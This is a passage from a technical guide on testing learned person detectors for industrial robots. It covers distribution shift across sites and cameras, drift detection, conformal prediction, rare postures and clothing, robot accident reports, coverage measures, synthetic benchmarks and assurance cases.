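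The method also assumes that only how often each condition occurs has changed. If "poor light" in the test meant dusk through a skylight, and on the night shift it means a few lamps that cast hard shadows, the 2% may not apply. The developer can divide the conditions more finely, but five levels of light, four kinds of clothing and four postures already make 80 combinations, and many will have few test encounters or none.

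Reweighting cannot correct for a combination that has no test encounters. Suppose that in 3% of encounters on the night shift, a forklift's headlights shine straight into the camera, which never happened in the test. The weight would be 0.03 divided by zero, which is undefined. The detector might find everyone in the glare or nobody, so if the miss rate in the other 97% of encounters is 1.24%, the overall rate lies between 1.2% and 4.2%. The width of this range equals the share of encounters with glare. In the PL d example, which allowed one miss in 60 million encounters, the developer could ignore glare only if it occurred in fewer than one in 60 million encounters. Otherwise, somebody has to test the detector in glare, or the robot has to stop whenever glare hits the camera.

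### Detectors at a new site

Only experiments can show how well a detector performs on unfamiliar inputs. For *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (2021), an early comparison from industry, Linder, Vaskevicius and colleagues took robots from Bosch's research department into a food-factory warehouse. The robots carried a two-dimensional laser scanner near the floor, a three-dimensional lidar (a laser sensor that returns a cloud of measured points) and a camera that records colour and depth.

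The researchers recorded more than 55 hours and labelled two scenes by hand, totalling three minutes. One was an open space with many people pushing carts, some of them sitting or kneeling. The other was a narrow storage room with one or two people standing close to shelves, walls or the robot. A detection counted if it was within half a metre of the person's true position. The table gives average precision for some of the detectors.

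| Detector | Sensor | Training data | Open space | Storage room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object3D | 3D lidar | Not public | 77.1% | 12.6% |
| PartA2-Net | 3D lidar | KITTI street scenes | 87.8% | 67.0% |
| PointPillars | 3D lidar | KITTI street scenes | 77.5% | 72.8% |
| SECOND | 3D lidar | KITTI street scenes | 82.3% | 87.5% |
| SECOND-DV | 3D lidar | KITTI street scenes | 82.9% | 90.4% |
| SECOND-DV | 3D lidar | The same warehouse | 94.4% | 97.9% |
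| DR-SPAAM | Flat laser scanner | An elderly-care facility | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| RGB-D YOLO | Colour and depth camera | Everyday photographs, synthetic people | 91.1% | 99.0% |

Object3D's performance dropped sharply in the storage room because it first groups neighbouring points into clusters, and this step failed when people stood close to a wall or the robot's handlebar. Most other detectors did better there than in the open space, where carts and other vehicles hid people. Which scene was harder depended on the detector, so a developer could not have predicted Object3D's failure from the scene alone.

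Rankings changed too. PointPillars had beaten SECOND on both KITTI and nuScenes, another driving dataset, but did worse than SECOND in both warehouse scenes. So even the claim that one detector is better than another may not hold at a new site.

The camera-based RGB-D YOLO did best without any training images from the warehouse, while the lidar detectors trained on street scenes lost more accuracy. Linder and colleagues had adjusted the lidar data for the sensor's different height, but this did not close the gap. Retraining helped more. Training SECOND-DV on about 27,000 frames from the same warehouse, which the camera-based detector labelled automatically, raised its average precision over both scenes from 86.0% to 93.9%, though its best balance of precision and recall fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.87. Three minutes of data from one warehouse is little evidence, and the scoring left out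 people who reflected fewer than seven laser points, some of whom a robot would still have to stop for.

A larger change of viewpoint can stop a detector from working at all. In *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026) mounted a lidar on an overhead crane, 2.94 metres above the floor, and ran detectors trained on driving data, which shows people from the front or side. They then retrained the detectors on 29 labelled scans of three people. The test set was 76 scans of ten other people. The miss rates below are 100% minus the published recall.

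| Detector | Within 1 m, before | Within 1 m, after | Within 5 m, before | Within 5 m, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 71% | 17% | 48% | 15% |
| VoxelNeXt | 52% | 3% | 57% | 27% |
| PointPillars | 100% | 23% | 100% | 57% |
| PV-RCNN | 100% | 55% | 100% | 76% |

The distances are horizontal, so someone within 1 metre was almost directly under the sensor. Before retraining, SECOND did worst on these people, presumably because a person seen from above looks least like a pedestrian in a street. Retraining on only 29 scans removed most of SECOND's misses, which is a strong reason to collect local data. But the matching rule was lenient, requiring an overlap of only 0.10 as seen from above, and SECOND still missed 15% of people. All the scans came from one hall, so the results are weak evidence of how the retrained detectors would do under another crane.

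In one of the five tasks of *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a robot perception competition, entrants adapt three-dimensional detectors to cars, drones and four-legged robots.

### New cameras and other datasets

Replacing the camera can change the inputs even if nothing else changes. Arbez and colleagues used two thermal cameras and calculated that a person 1.75 metres tall and 50 metres away would be 28.8 pixels tall on one and 40.8 on the other. Pictures from different cameras may also differ in ways other than size. *UniISP* (2026) describes software that turns raw camera data into pictures for people and detectors. When its developers trained the system on night-time pictures from a Sony camera and tested it on pictures from a Nikon, it reached a mean average precision of 32.1 for people, bicycles and cars. Training on Nikon pictures raised this to 38.4. The developers regard 32.1 as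 reasonable transfer, and part of the difference may be due to the larger Nikon collection.

In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of changed inputs from those of changed labels. They trained a separate detector on each of four datasets, two of everyday photographs and two of street scenes, and tested each detector on all four. Averaging their published scores gives a mean average precision of 0.32 when the training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 0.12 when they came from different ones.

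Some of this loss could have come from datasets using different names for the same object. When the researchers rescored the detectors and accepted any name close enough in meaning to the right one, the scores between datasets rose by only 0.012 to 0.036. Most of the loss must have other causes, most likely unfamiliar pictures. Datasets may also have different rules about which objects to box, and accepting similar names doesn't correct for that. The scores cover all the object classes that two datasets share, and the loss for people alone may be smaller.

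Arbez and colleagues tested pedestrian detection across thermal datasets and concluded that their dataset has strong potential to generalise to other driving scenes. Two of the five researchers work for the company that makes the cameras. The tests also concern roads, where people are often much farther away than they would be from a robot arm.

A developer with recordings from several sites can estimate how much worse a detector will perform at a new one by training it on all the sites but one and testing it on the site left out. *One-Shot Badminton Shuttle Detection for Mobile Robots* (2026) describes this test for a robot that looks for shuttlecocks. The researchers left out each of five locations in turn, then each of 11 backgrounds, because scores had varied widely between subsets. But even if a detector passes at five randomly chosen sites, it could still fail at up to 45% of sites,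 at 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

### A case of modest losses

Some learned systems handle new people better. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 10,000 demonstrations in which a person shares a workspace with a two-armed robot, and used them to train manipulation policies, which are networks that turn camera images directly into arm movements. These policies don't output whether a person is present, so their success rate doesn't directly measure how often they fail to detect someone.

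One of the policies succeeded in 75.8% of trials across six tasks under familiar conditions, 65.0% with unfamiliar clothing colours, and 64.2% with operators of unfamiliar build. Most of the additional failures were errors in handling objects, and the robot generally still gave way to people. Each average covers 120 trials, 20 per task. Song and colleagues give no error bars, but if the trials were independent, the drop in success rate with unfamiliar clothing colours could be between zero and about 22 percentage points. All the data come from a single environment, and the test with an unfamiliar backdrop kept the same table, so Song and colleagues do not claim that the policy would work in a new room.

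In another test, two people worked beside the robot on a task for which all the training data showed only one person. The success rate stayed at 65%, and the robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time. Two collisions are too few to estimate a rate, but they happened in a situation missing from the training data and would not have been apparent from the success rate alone.

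### Site tests, drift detection and retraining

The most direct remedy is a site acceptance test, in which people stage encounters in the workplace before the robot goes into service. Even a short test exposes a large drop in detection performance. A detector that misses 48% of people, as SECOND did under the crane, would get through ten independent encounters without a miss about once in 700 attempts. Smaller drops take more encounters to detect. At the night shift's miss rate of 1.24%, 300 encounters would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one miss, but only if the testers come at night or at least recreate the night shift's mix of light.

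The test also assumes that the site stays the same. Drift detection software is meant to detect changes by comparing recent sensor data with the test data, for example in brightness, the size of the detected boxes or the detector's confidence values. It raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would explain. It needs no labels, so it can run continuously.

How quickly a statistical test detects a change in the workplace depends on how common the change is. Suppose the share of encounters in poor light rises from 5% to 10%. A simple test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 150 encounters to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, which takes two and a half hours at 60 encounters an hour. At the same rate, a new condition that occurs in one encounter in 10,000 would appear about once per week of continuous operation and barely change the averages.

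Drift detection also assumes that the measured quantities change when the miss rate does. New posters on a wall may set off an alarm although the detector works as well as before. A drop in the number of detected people may mean that fewer people came or that the detector is missing more of them. And if the plant changes its rule on forklift drivers, the pictures stay the same and there is nothing for the software to notice. (Monitors that check each picture and stop the robot at once are a separate safety layer.)

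Retraining on local data can reduce the losses, as it did in the warehouse and under the crane. This depends on the new data covering the new conditions and on a person or a better detector being able to label them correctly. If a camera-based detector labels the training data, the new detector may learn to miss people similar to those the first one missed.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of setting a threshold or margin so that errors stay below a chosen rate, whatever detector the developer uses. Suppose a developer records 99 people at a site, notes the detector's confidence for each, and sets the threshold at the lowest of the 99 values. The detector will miss the next person only if its confidence for that person is lower than for all the others. If the 100 people are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order, each is equally likely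 to have the lowest value. The chance that the detector misses the next person is therefore at most 1 in 100.

This guarantee requires no model of the detector or of human appearance, but it has limits even when the workplace matches the test data. Guaranteeing at most one miss in 60 million would take recordings of about 60 million people, and if the detector drew no box around one of them, no threshold could achieve the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If the detector is allowed to miss people in 1% of encounters, and 5% of encounters take place in poor light, all the misses could occur in poor light, where the detector would then miss one person in five.

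A shift in conditions removes the guarantee altogether. If the 99 people came by day and the next one comes at night, their order is no longer arbitrary. Successive frames aren't exchangeable either, and a moving robot adds to the dependence between them, because each situation depends on what the robot and the people did before.

In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this difference. Their simulated robot had to keep 1 metre away from people while predicting how they would move. At each step it calculated a safety value from the predicted movements and chose only actions that kept this value above a margin. The researchers calibrated the margin by comparing the predicted safety values with the true ones in simulated encounters, giving later time steps more weight.

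The calibration ensures that, on average, the prediction error exceeds the margin by less than 0.01 + β, where β measures how far the data are from exchangeable. To turn this average into a 99% guarantee, the proof by Gonzales and colleagues adds a second margin of (0.01 + β) / 0.01, which is 1 when β is zero and grows by 1 for every 0.01 of β. When the robot and the person both stand still, the safety value is roughly the square of their distance in metres, minus 1, so a second margin of 1 would keep them at least 1.41 metres apart, and a second margin of 2 at least 1.73 metres. But β is hard to calculate in practice, and Gonzales and colleagues rely on it being small when conditions change gradually.

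They simulated 100 head-on meetings with one person and 500 runs among crowds.

| Method | Collisions, head-on | Reached goal, head-on | Collisions, crowd | Reached goal, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for prediction errors | 16.0% | 100.0% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0.0% | 14.0% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin adapted to the situation | 2.0% | 78.0% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adapted margin gave by far the best compromise, but Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot did not quite meet its 99% target. They attribute the shortfall to the network that estimates the margin during the run, because its estimates are imperfect and the proof doesn't cover them. The target is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies to a single time step and a head-on run has 80 steps. A robot that kept its distance with a probability of 99% at each step, independently, would still come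 too close at some point in 55% of runs.

Gonzales and colleagues based their model of how people move in crowds on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present. If people move differently around a real robot, the calibration no longer fits. The researchers name distribution shift as a limitation of their method.

### When earlier results lapse

A change in the workplace rarely makes an old test worthless, but it may leave only part of it usable.

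| Change | What shifts | What remains usable |
|---|---|---|
| New night shift | Frequencies | The miss rate for each level of light |
| Moved rack | Inputs in some aisles | Results for the other aisles |
| Forklift drivers now count as people | Labels | The recordings, after relabelling |
| New camera or camera height | Inputs everywhere | The list of situations to record again |
| Workers get used to the robot | Frequencies, perhaps inputs | Miss rates by distance and direction of approach |
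| Retrained detector | The detector itself | Test recordings that nobody used for training |

Depending on the miss rate claimed, the developer may have to test again before the robot continues to work. If a change affects only a share s of encounters, the new miss rate can be at most the old one plus s. Suppose the old test supports a miss rate below 0.3%, the claim is "below 1%", and the moved rack affects 0.5% of encounters. Even if the detector misses everybody beside the rack, the miss rate stays below 0.8% and the claim still holds. If the rack affects 2% of encounters, the developer needs new tests there. For a claim of one miss in 60 million encounters, nearly every change is too large to ignore, unless another safeguard covers it.

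An updated detector needs a different check, because its total score can improve while it develops new weaknesses. In the lighting example, the old version missed 39 people in 20,000 encounters. Suppose the new version misses 30, including 12 that the old version found. Those 12 are worth examining because they may all be, for example, people in orange jackets standing in front of an orange rack. The developer can find them by running both versions on the same recordings and listing every person only the new version misses.

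This comparison works only if the developer knows that something has changed. A camera supplier may alter the automatic exposure in a routine software update, making every picture slightly darker even though the detector and the hall are the same. The test record should therefore include the software versions of both the camera and the detector, so that an update to either prompts a new test.

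## Rare situations in which people are hard to detect

A developer can test a detector at the right site and on the right shifts and still learn very little about how well it detects a worker lying on the floor, because hardly anyone lies down during the test. Test data need to cover rare events like this, which can cause most of a detector's misses.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a person who is lying down or crouching, and the detector misses 30% of these people but only 0.01% of everyone else. In a million encounters, it misses 300 of the 1,000 people who are lying down or crouching and about 100 of the other 999,000. These rare cases therefore account for about 75% of all misses, although the overall miss rate is only 0.04%.

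A test with 5,000 random encounters would include about five people lying or crouching. The detector would miss two people per test on average, but about one test in seven would produce no misses. After a test with no misses, the developer could use the rule of three to claim a miss rate below 0.06%. The claim would be true, but nobody could tell from it that the detector misses nearly a third of people who are lying or crouching. Analyzing the five rare encounters separately would not help much, because finding all five people is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. Collecting 300 such encounters would take about 300,000 encounters in total, or seven months of continuous operation at 60 an hour.

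### Three meanings of "rare"

People call a situation rare when it seldom occurs in the workplace, when the dataset has few examples of it, or when detectors perform poorly on it. These properties don't always go together. The table shows which would plausibly apply to situations in a warehouse that uses a detector trained on street scenes.

| Situation | Rare in the warehouse? | Rare in the street scenes? | Hard for the detector? |
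|---|---|---|---|
| Worker lying on the floor | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Worker half hidden by a pallet load | No | Partly, since cars hide people instead | Often |
| Worker in reflective clothing | No | Yes | Depends on the light and the camera |
| Visitor in an ordinary coat | Yes | No | Probably not |

A situation's contribution to the overall miss rate in a workplace is how often it occurs there multiplied by the detector's miss rate for it. A visitor in a coat may be as uncommon as a worker on the floor but adds almost nothing to the total, because the detector rarely misses such visitors. A situation's rarity in the dataset isn't part of this calculation, but it matters because the detector had few examples to learn from and the test has few chances to expose the weakness.

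### Posture, cover and clothing

Kurzidem and colleagues found that their detector was weak at detecting people who were partly hidden, in unusual poses or wearing unexpected clothing. Research on farm robots provides a larger body of evidence on the first two. *People in the weeds* (2015) tested three detectors from urban pedestrian research on recordings from an autonomous tractor. In these recordings, weeds and branches often hid people, and some people were not standing.

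*Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture*, from the National Robotics Engineering Center, describes a later benchmark from the same university, with about 76,000 labelled images of people and 19,000 images without any. Its records let a developer evaluate the effects of cover, posture, movement and distance separately. The centre's researchers tested three leading urban detectors and a network of their own, and concluded that success on urban data does not transfer directly to agriculture.

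The benchmark's headline score has the same drawback in a safety argument as average precision. It averages the detection rate over 45 combinations of five overlap thresholds and nine false-positive rates, but a robot would use only one combination.

The clearest evidence on clothing comes from tests of cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, tested whether conspicuous clothing affects the systems that brake for pedestrians at night. It used three 2023 car models and an adult-sized dummy that crossed the car's path at a right angle. According to *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino, 2025), the cars drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) with no road lighting, 10 lux or the federally recommended 20 lux. The dummy wore black in some runs and reflective clothing in others.

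| Car | Earlier IIHS rating at night | Result in the clothing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subaru Forester | Superior, the highest | Avoided the dummy in all but one run |
| Honda CR-V | Advanced | Hit the dummy in 84% of runs |
| Mazda CX-5 | Not rated | Hit the dummy in 88% of runs |

The percentages combine results for all the clothing and lighting conditions, so they don't measure the effect of reflective clothing alone. But neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed down when the dummy's clothes had reflective markings. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers. A car could therefore earn a good rating without being tested on the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) concludes that some car makers need to adjust their systems.

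These tests measured the whole system, from sensor to brakes. Two of the cars did not slow down, so the fault probably lay in detection or in the decision to brake. The Forester's result shows that the weakness is avoidable. The results can't be used to estimate a miss rate for robots, because reflective strips send a headlamp's light straight back towards the car, whereas factory lighting usually comes from the ceiling. A robot with its own lamp may have the same problem, though. A developer can test for this by having someone in the plant's own reflective vest walk towards the robot with the ceiling lights on and then off.

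Factory tests can separate the effect of clothing from the effect of camera position. *Discussion of using Machine Learning for Safety Purposes in Human Detection* describes an experiment in which researchers recorded people wearing different clothes in a workspace shared with robots. They then evaluated two detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD, from two camera viewpoints.

Measured miss rates for children and wheelchair users near robots are hard to find. The standard IIHS test includes a child dummy, but the clothing study used only the adult-sized one. JAAD, the pedestrian dataset that Gauerhof and colleagues examined, included children but nobody with a disability. Wheelchair users have a seated person's height and outline, and the chair may hide their legs, so a detector could plausibly miss them more often than people on foot.

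### Unsafe moments in robot recordings

Collecting more robot recordings is a slow way to fill such gaps. Only 4.1% of frames were unsafe in the recordings Farooq and colleagues used to test vision-language models. Without the PAL Robotics recordings, where a wall could make a frame unsafe, the share falls to 1.8% (211 frames from HuRoN and 246 from CrowdBot).

Those 457 frames come from far fewer events. If a camera takes ten frames a second and a person stays too close for two seconds, one event fills 20 frames, and 457 frames amount to about 23 events. Because frames from the same recording are not independent, Farooq and colleagues treat each of the 25 recordings as one unit in their main comparisons. A situation that occurs in none of 25 recordings could still occur in up to 11% of similar recordings, at 95% confidence.

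If one person in 1,000 is lying down or crouching, the 457 frames would more likely than not include no such person, even if every frame came from a separate encounter. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to risks around robots, uses generated video partly because safety-critical events are rare in recorded robot data.

### The death at a vegetable plant in Goseong

In November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man at a vegetable packaging plant in Goseong, South Korea. The police account differs from the widely known version, in which the robot mistook the man for a box of peppers, which would be a perception failure of the kind a benchmark might have exposed.

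The Yonhap news agency first reported, citing police, that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box (relayed by The Korea Times, 2023). A day later, police spoke to reporters directly. Kang Jin-gi, head of the local investigations department, said the robot was not an advanced machine with artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets (CBS News, *Industrial robot crushes worker to death*, 2023). Police also said the man worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check whether this one worked properly. The robot's arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt.

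A second police official, speaking anonymously, said the robot's sensors were meant to identify boxes. Security footage indicated that the man had moved near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. The official denied that the robot had confused a human with a box. According to Kim's Associated Press report, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine.

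Some newspapers kept the earlier version, in which the robot mistook the man for a box. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* had the confusion in its headline, and also reported that sensor problems had delayed the test run by two days. Global News combined the two accounts, writing that the robot was too simple to tell the employee from the box. A later article, Segye Ilbo's *‘로봇 직원’ 때문에… 年 2.4명꼴 목숨 잃었다*, repeats that the robot mistook a person for a box, and dates the accident to July.

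The police statements are preliminary, and the detail about the footage comes from one unnamed official. If the statements are right, the robot had no person detector. It reacted to a box, as its makers intended, while a man was holding the box. The case is therefore not evidence of how often learned detectors miss people. It does show a situation that a detector would have to handle, in which a technician is within the robot's reach outside normal production and a load hides part of his body.

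Non-routine work such as repair, inspection and setup takes up a small part of a robot's operating time but accounts for a large part of its accidents. Segye Ilbo counted 26 deaths involving industrial robots in South Korea from 2014 to 2024. About 60% of accidents happened during non-routine work, and in about 83% of those, nobody had stopped the robot first. A test set recorded during ordinary production would show few people doing this work.

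A separate death in the same county in September 2026 followed this pattern. According to the company's account in *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사* (Lee, 2026), workers had stopped a palletising robot to deal with a fault, and their colleagues restarted it without noticing that one man was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (Choi, 2026) reports that the labour ministry found nobody had applied the lock and warning sign required during repairs. The man's usual job was driving a forklift. A detector monitoring the inside of the cell might have prevented the restart if it could recognise somebody bending over a pallet among stacked goods.

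People also get into places that a machine's sensors may not cover. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes how the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on a 45-year-old man and killed him at an American water-bottling plant. Strips of plastic torn from pallet wrapping had often obstructed the sensors on the plant's driverless forklifts. Developers can use such reports to add "person under raised forks" and "plastic over the sensor" to a new system's list of required cases before it injures anyone.

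### Measuring coverage

Coverage measures describe how much of such a list the test data include. The simplest is a grid over the operating conditions. Suppose a developer sorts encounters into six categories of posture, four of how much of the person is hidden, five of clothing, four of light and three of distance. This gives 6 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,440 cells, and coverage is the share of cells with at least one encounter.

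With 5,000 encounters, the average is 3.5 per cell, but most encounters will fall into a few cells with standing workers in good light. Showing a miss rate below 1% in every cell would take 300 encounters in each, or 432,000 in total. The grid also leaves out factors outside its five attributes, such as a dirty lens, and variation within a cell. For example, "crouching" covers both a worker who faces the camera and one whose back looks like a sack.

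Software testers often reduce the number of cases by requiring only that every pair of values from different attributes occur together at least once, for example "lying" with "dim light". The five attributes have 191 such pairs, and each encounter covers ten of them. The developer needs at least 30 encounters, because each of the six postures has to occur with each of the five kinds of clothing, but few more if the encounters are chosen well.

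But some weaknesses appear only when three conditions coincide, for example when a worker is crouching, half hidden, and in dim light. There are 818 possible combinations of three, and covering each at least once takes at least 120 encounters. Even then, one encounter per combination is weak evidence, because a detector that misses 30% of people in a given situation still has a 70% chance of passing a single test.

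Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, propose a score that takes both risk and numbers into account. Each cell gets a weight based on how often the situation should occur and how severe the harm would be, and a minimum number of independent encounters. The score is

coverage = (total weight of the cells that reach their minimum) / (total weight of all cells)

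A separate rule requires every safety-critical cell to reach its minimum, whatever the score. The example below divides the 5,000 random encounters into three cells with invented weights.

| Cell | Weight | Encounters required | Encounters recorded | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, in full view | 5 | 300 | 4,600 | Yes |
| Half hidden by a load | 3 | 300 | 395 | Yes |
| Lying or crouching (critical) | 2 | 300 | 5 | No |

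Coverage is 8/10, or 80%, but the dataset fails because the critical cell is nearly empty. Without the separate rule, a developer could report 80% coverage and leave that gap unfilled. Yang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a hospital robot that meets a wheelchair user at night in a crowded corridor with a wet floor. They point out that 100,000 daytime runs through empty corridors would not cover it.

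Yang and colleagues want developers to fix the weights before evaluation and to derive the minimum counts from the failure rate they hope to show. Repeated runs from one session don't count as independent, and real and synthetic encounters need separate totals. These rules prevent the most obvious ways of inflating the coverage score. But if the minimum is 300, a cell with 299 encounters counts the same as an empty one. The score also ignores the detector's results, so a detector could miss all 300 people in a cell without lowering it. They therefore also require the upper confidence bound on unsafe behaviour to stay below a limit in every critical cell. Neither condition helps with situations missing from the list.

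The Good-Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses that gap. It estimates the probability that the next encounter will be of a kind that has not occurred before:

probability of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of encounters)

We can estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind from the share of recorded encounters whose kind occurs only once. If one of these encounters were removed, the remaining records would contain no example of its kind. If annotators sort 5,000 encounters into kinds and find 40 kinds with a single example, the estimate is 40/5,000, or 0.8%. At 60 encounters an hour, the robot would meet a new kind about every two hours.

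The estimate does not show what the new kinds are or whether the detector can handle them. It also depends on how finely the annotators sort encounters into kinds. It approaches 100% if they treat every combination of posture, load and jacket as its own kind, because nearly every encounter is then unique, but soon falls to zero if they use only "standing" and "not standing". Even with sensible categories, some kinds may remain undiscovered when the estimate is zero, since a kind that makes up 0.06% of encounters has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 5,000. The calculation requires a random sample of encounters from the workplace, so a developer can't apply it to staged or hand-picked cases.

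### Selecting and staging hard cases

A developer who already has a large pool of recordings can search it for difficult cases and spend the annotators' time on those. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) tested this on 1,000 frames from a road dataset. A language model suggested risky conditions, and an engineer narrowed them to six that software could tag automatically: darkness, people near vehicles, small figures, blur, glare and crowds. Each condition had a weight, and the program selected the 200 frames with the highest total weight.

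In a random selection of 200 frames, 34.0% showed what Hüger calls a critical failure, a missed pedestrian in a frame with at least one risk tag, compared with 98.5% of the 200 highest-scoring frames. The improvement looks larger than it is because only 366 of the 1,000 frames had any tag, and untagged frames can't count as critical failures even if the detector misses people in them. The share of critical failures in a random selection could therefore hardly have been much above 37%, and it would have been roughly 93% in a random selection of tagged frames.

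Three of the six tags also came from the output of the detector being tested. If it found nobody in a frame, it could not tag the frame for small figures, crowds or people near vehicles. This may explain why the detector missed a smaller share of people in the high-risk frames (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%). Hüger warns that such tags may share the detector's weaknesses and that the failure score is not an unbiased measure of performance. Selection also could not make up for the lack of dark frames, since the pool of 1,000 contained only two.

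Testers can fill such gaps by staging the missing situations. *EmbodiSafety* describes physically staging safety-critical events as unsafe or impractical, which is true of collisions but not of most tests of a person detector. The camera works even when the robot's arm has no power, so a volunteer can safely lie down beside it. At one encounter a minute, 300 encounters take five hours.

Suppose the detector misses 90 of 300 staged people who lie or crouch, a miss rate of 30%, or between 25% and 35% allowing for chance. To work out how much this adds to the overall miss rate, the developer also has to know how often people lie or crouch at the site, which a staged test can't measure. If people did so in five of 5,000 random encounters, the true frequency could be between 0.03% and 0.23%. At a 30% miss rate, these people would add between 0.01 and 0.07 percentage points to the overall miss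 rate. Somebody has to count them from recordings or with another sensor, because the detector's own log would leave out the 30% it misses.

Staged encounters may also differ from real ones. Someone who faints between two racks won't lie as neatly as a volunteer who has chosen a comfortable position. And if three colleagues take turns lying on the same mat, the 300 encounters are far from independent.

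### Synthetic and simulated events

Generated images and simulations allow much more variety at little cost. In *EmbodiSafety*, a language model combines options for the robot, camera viewpoint, surroundings and hazard in proportions set by the designers, then expands the combinations into scenarios for video generation. Because the designers set the proportions, how often a hazard appears in the benchmark does not show how often it occurs in any workplace.

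*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) introduces Touch-SafeBench, which uses a physics simulator. A four-legged robot follows a walking person around a home or moves objects in the same room. There are 2,940 episodes, covering every combination of 49 scenes, two tasks, ten random starts and three human appearances. The simulator records every contact and supplies the labels.

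Wang and colleagues tested three vision-language models on short clips of three moments each. One task was to classify the robot as safe, touching the surroundings or touching a person, and the other was to warn of a coming collision. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the classes equally. The model scores are the best across all inputs, and the expert saw images from all the cameras.

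| | Current contact | Coming collision |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 56.2% (GPT-5.5) | 51.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Human expert | 74.1% | 75.3% |

On average across inputs, the models recognised only 39% of collisions with people and 21% of those with the surroundings. The expert also did badly on collisions with the surroundings when limited to the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, because neither showed the whole robot. A developer who finds this kind of weakness should move or add cameras before retraining the model.

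The test has 150 clips of each class, so a third of the clips in the warning task show an imminent collision with a person, a far larger share than in any workplace. On average, the models recognised 57% of these collisions and raised false alarms in 56% of near misses, in which the robot and the person came close but did not touch. The balanced score does not show how many false alarms these rates would produce where collisions are rare. With 1,000 near misses for every collision, a monitor with these rates would raise almost 1,000 false alarms for each collision it correctly predicted.

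Wang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.5 on real recordings of people walking near a mobile robot. It was right about the current situation in 52% of cases, no better than guessing between two answers, and it raised an alarm in 10 of 12 near misses. This suggests that the failures were not caused only by the artificial images. But the recordings contain no collisions, and the camera was on a person's head. Touch-SafeBench also has only three human appearances and was not designed to test whether a detector finds people who are lying down or wearing protective suits.

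If a simulation includes such people, Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the difference between the simulated and real failure rates, with its uncertainty. Suppose a detector misses 5% of simulated people on the floor but 30% of real people staged there (15 of 50). The difference is 25 percentage points, so the 5% is useless as an estimate of the real miss rate. The developer can still use the simulation to find the worst poses and then stage them with real people.

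## Combining benchmark results with other safety evidence

Even a detector that finds every worker, standing or lying, can't prevent a collision unless the rest of the robot uses its detections to stop in time.

In the earlier example, an arm that brakes in 0.4 seconds needs a separation distance of 1.78 metres. If the brake wears until it takes 0.6 seconds, the worker walks another 0.32 metres in the extra time and the arm moves another 0.10 metres, so the required distance grows to 2.20 metres. No test of the detector would reveal the wear, so a technician has to measure the stopping time at regular intervals, with the heaviest load the arm carries.

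The failure rate that a performance level allows also has to cover the other parts of the chain. For PL d, the limit is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for the whole chain. If the controller and the brakes account for 4 × 10⁻⁷, 6 × 10⁻⁷ is left for the detector. At 60 encounters an hour, the detector can then miss at most one in 100 million encounters, instead of one in 60 million. Since 1,000 staged encounters without a miss only support an upper bound of 0.3% on the miss rate, other evidence has to cover most of the difference between that bound and the required rate.

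### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim such as "the arm stops before it reaches a person". The developer divides this claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. Assessors then look for defeaters, which are findings that would undercut a claim. The table shows part of an invented case for the arm in the production hall.

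| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds people near the arm | 1,000 staged encounters without a miss | The same three colleagues took part in all of them |
| The hall matches the test data | A light meter log and an inspection | The plant moved a rack after the inspection |
| The arm stops in time | Measured delay and braking time | The technician measured with an empty gripper |
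| A laser scanner catches people the detector misses | Tests of the scanner | A pallet load can block both sensors |

A defeater can weaken the support for a claim without proving the claim false. If only three colleagues took part in the test of a person detector, the detector may still find everyone, but the test no longer shows that it does. The developer can test more people, narrow the claim, or change the robot so that its safety no longer depends on the claim. If none of this removes the doubt, the developer should state it beside the top claim in the safety case, where whoever approves the robot will read it.

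### AMLAS stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. Each of its six stages ends with a template for one part of the argument, which developers fill in with their own evidence.

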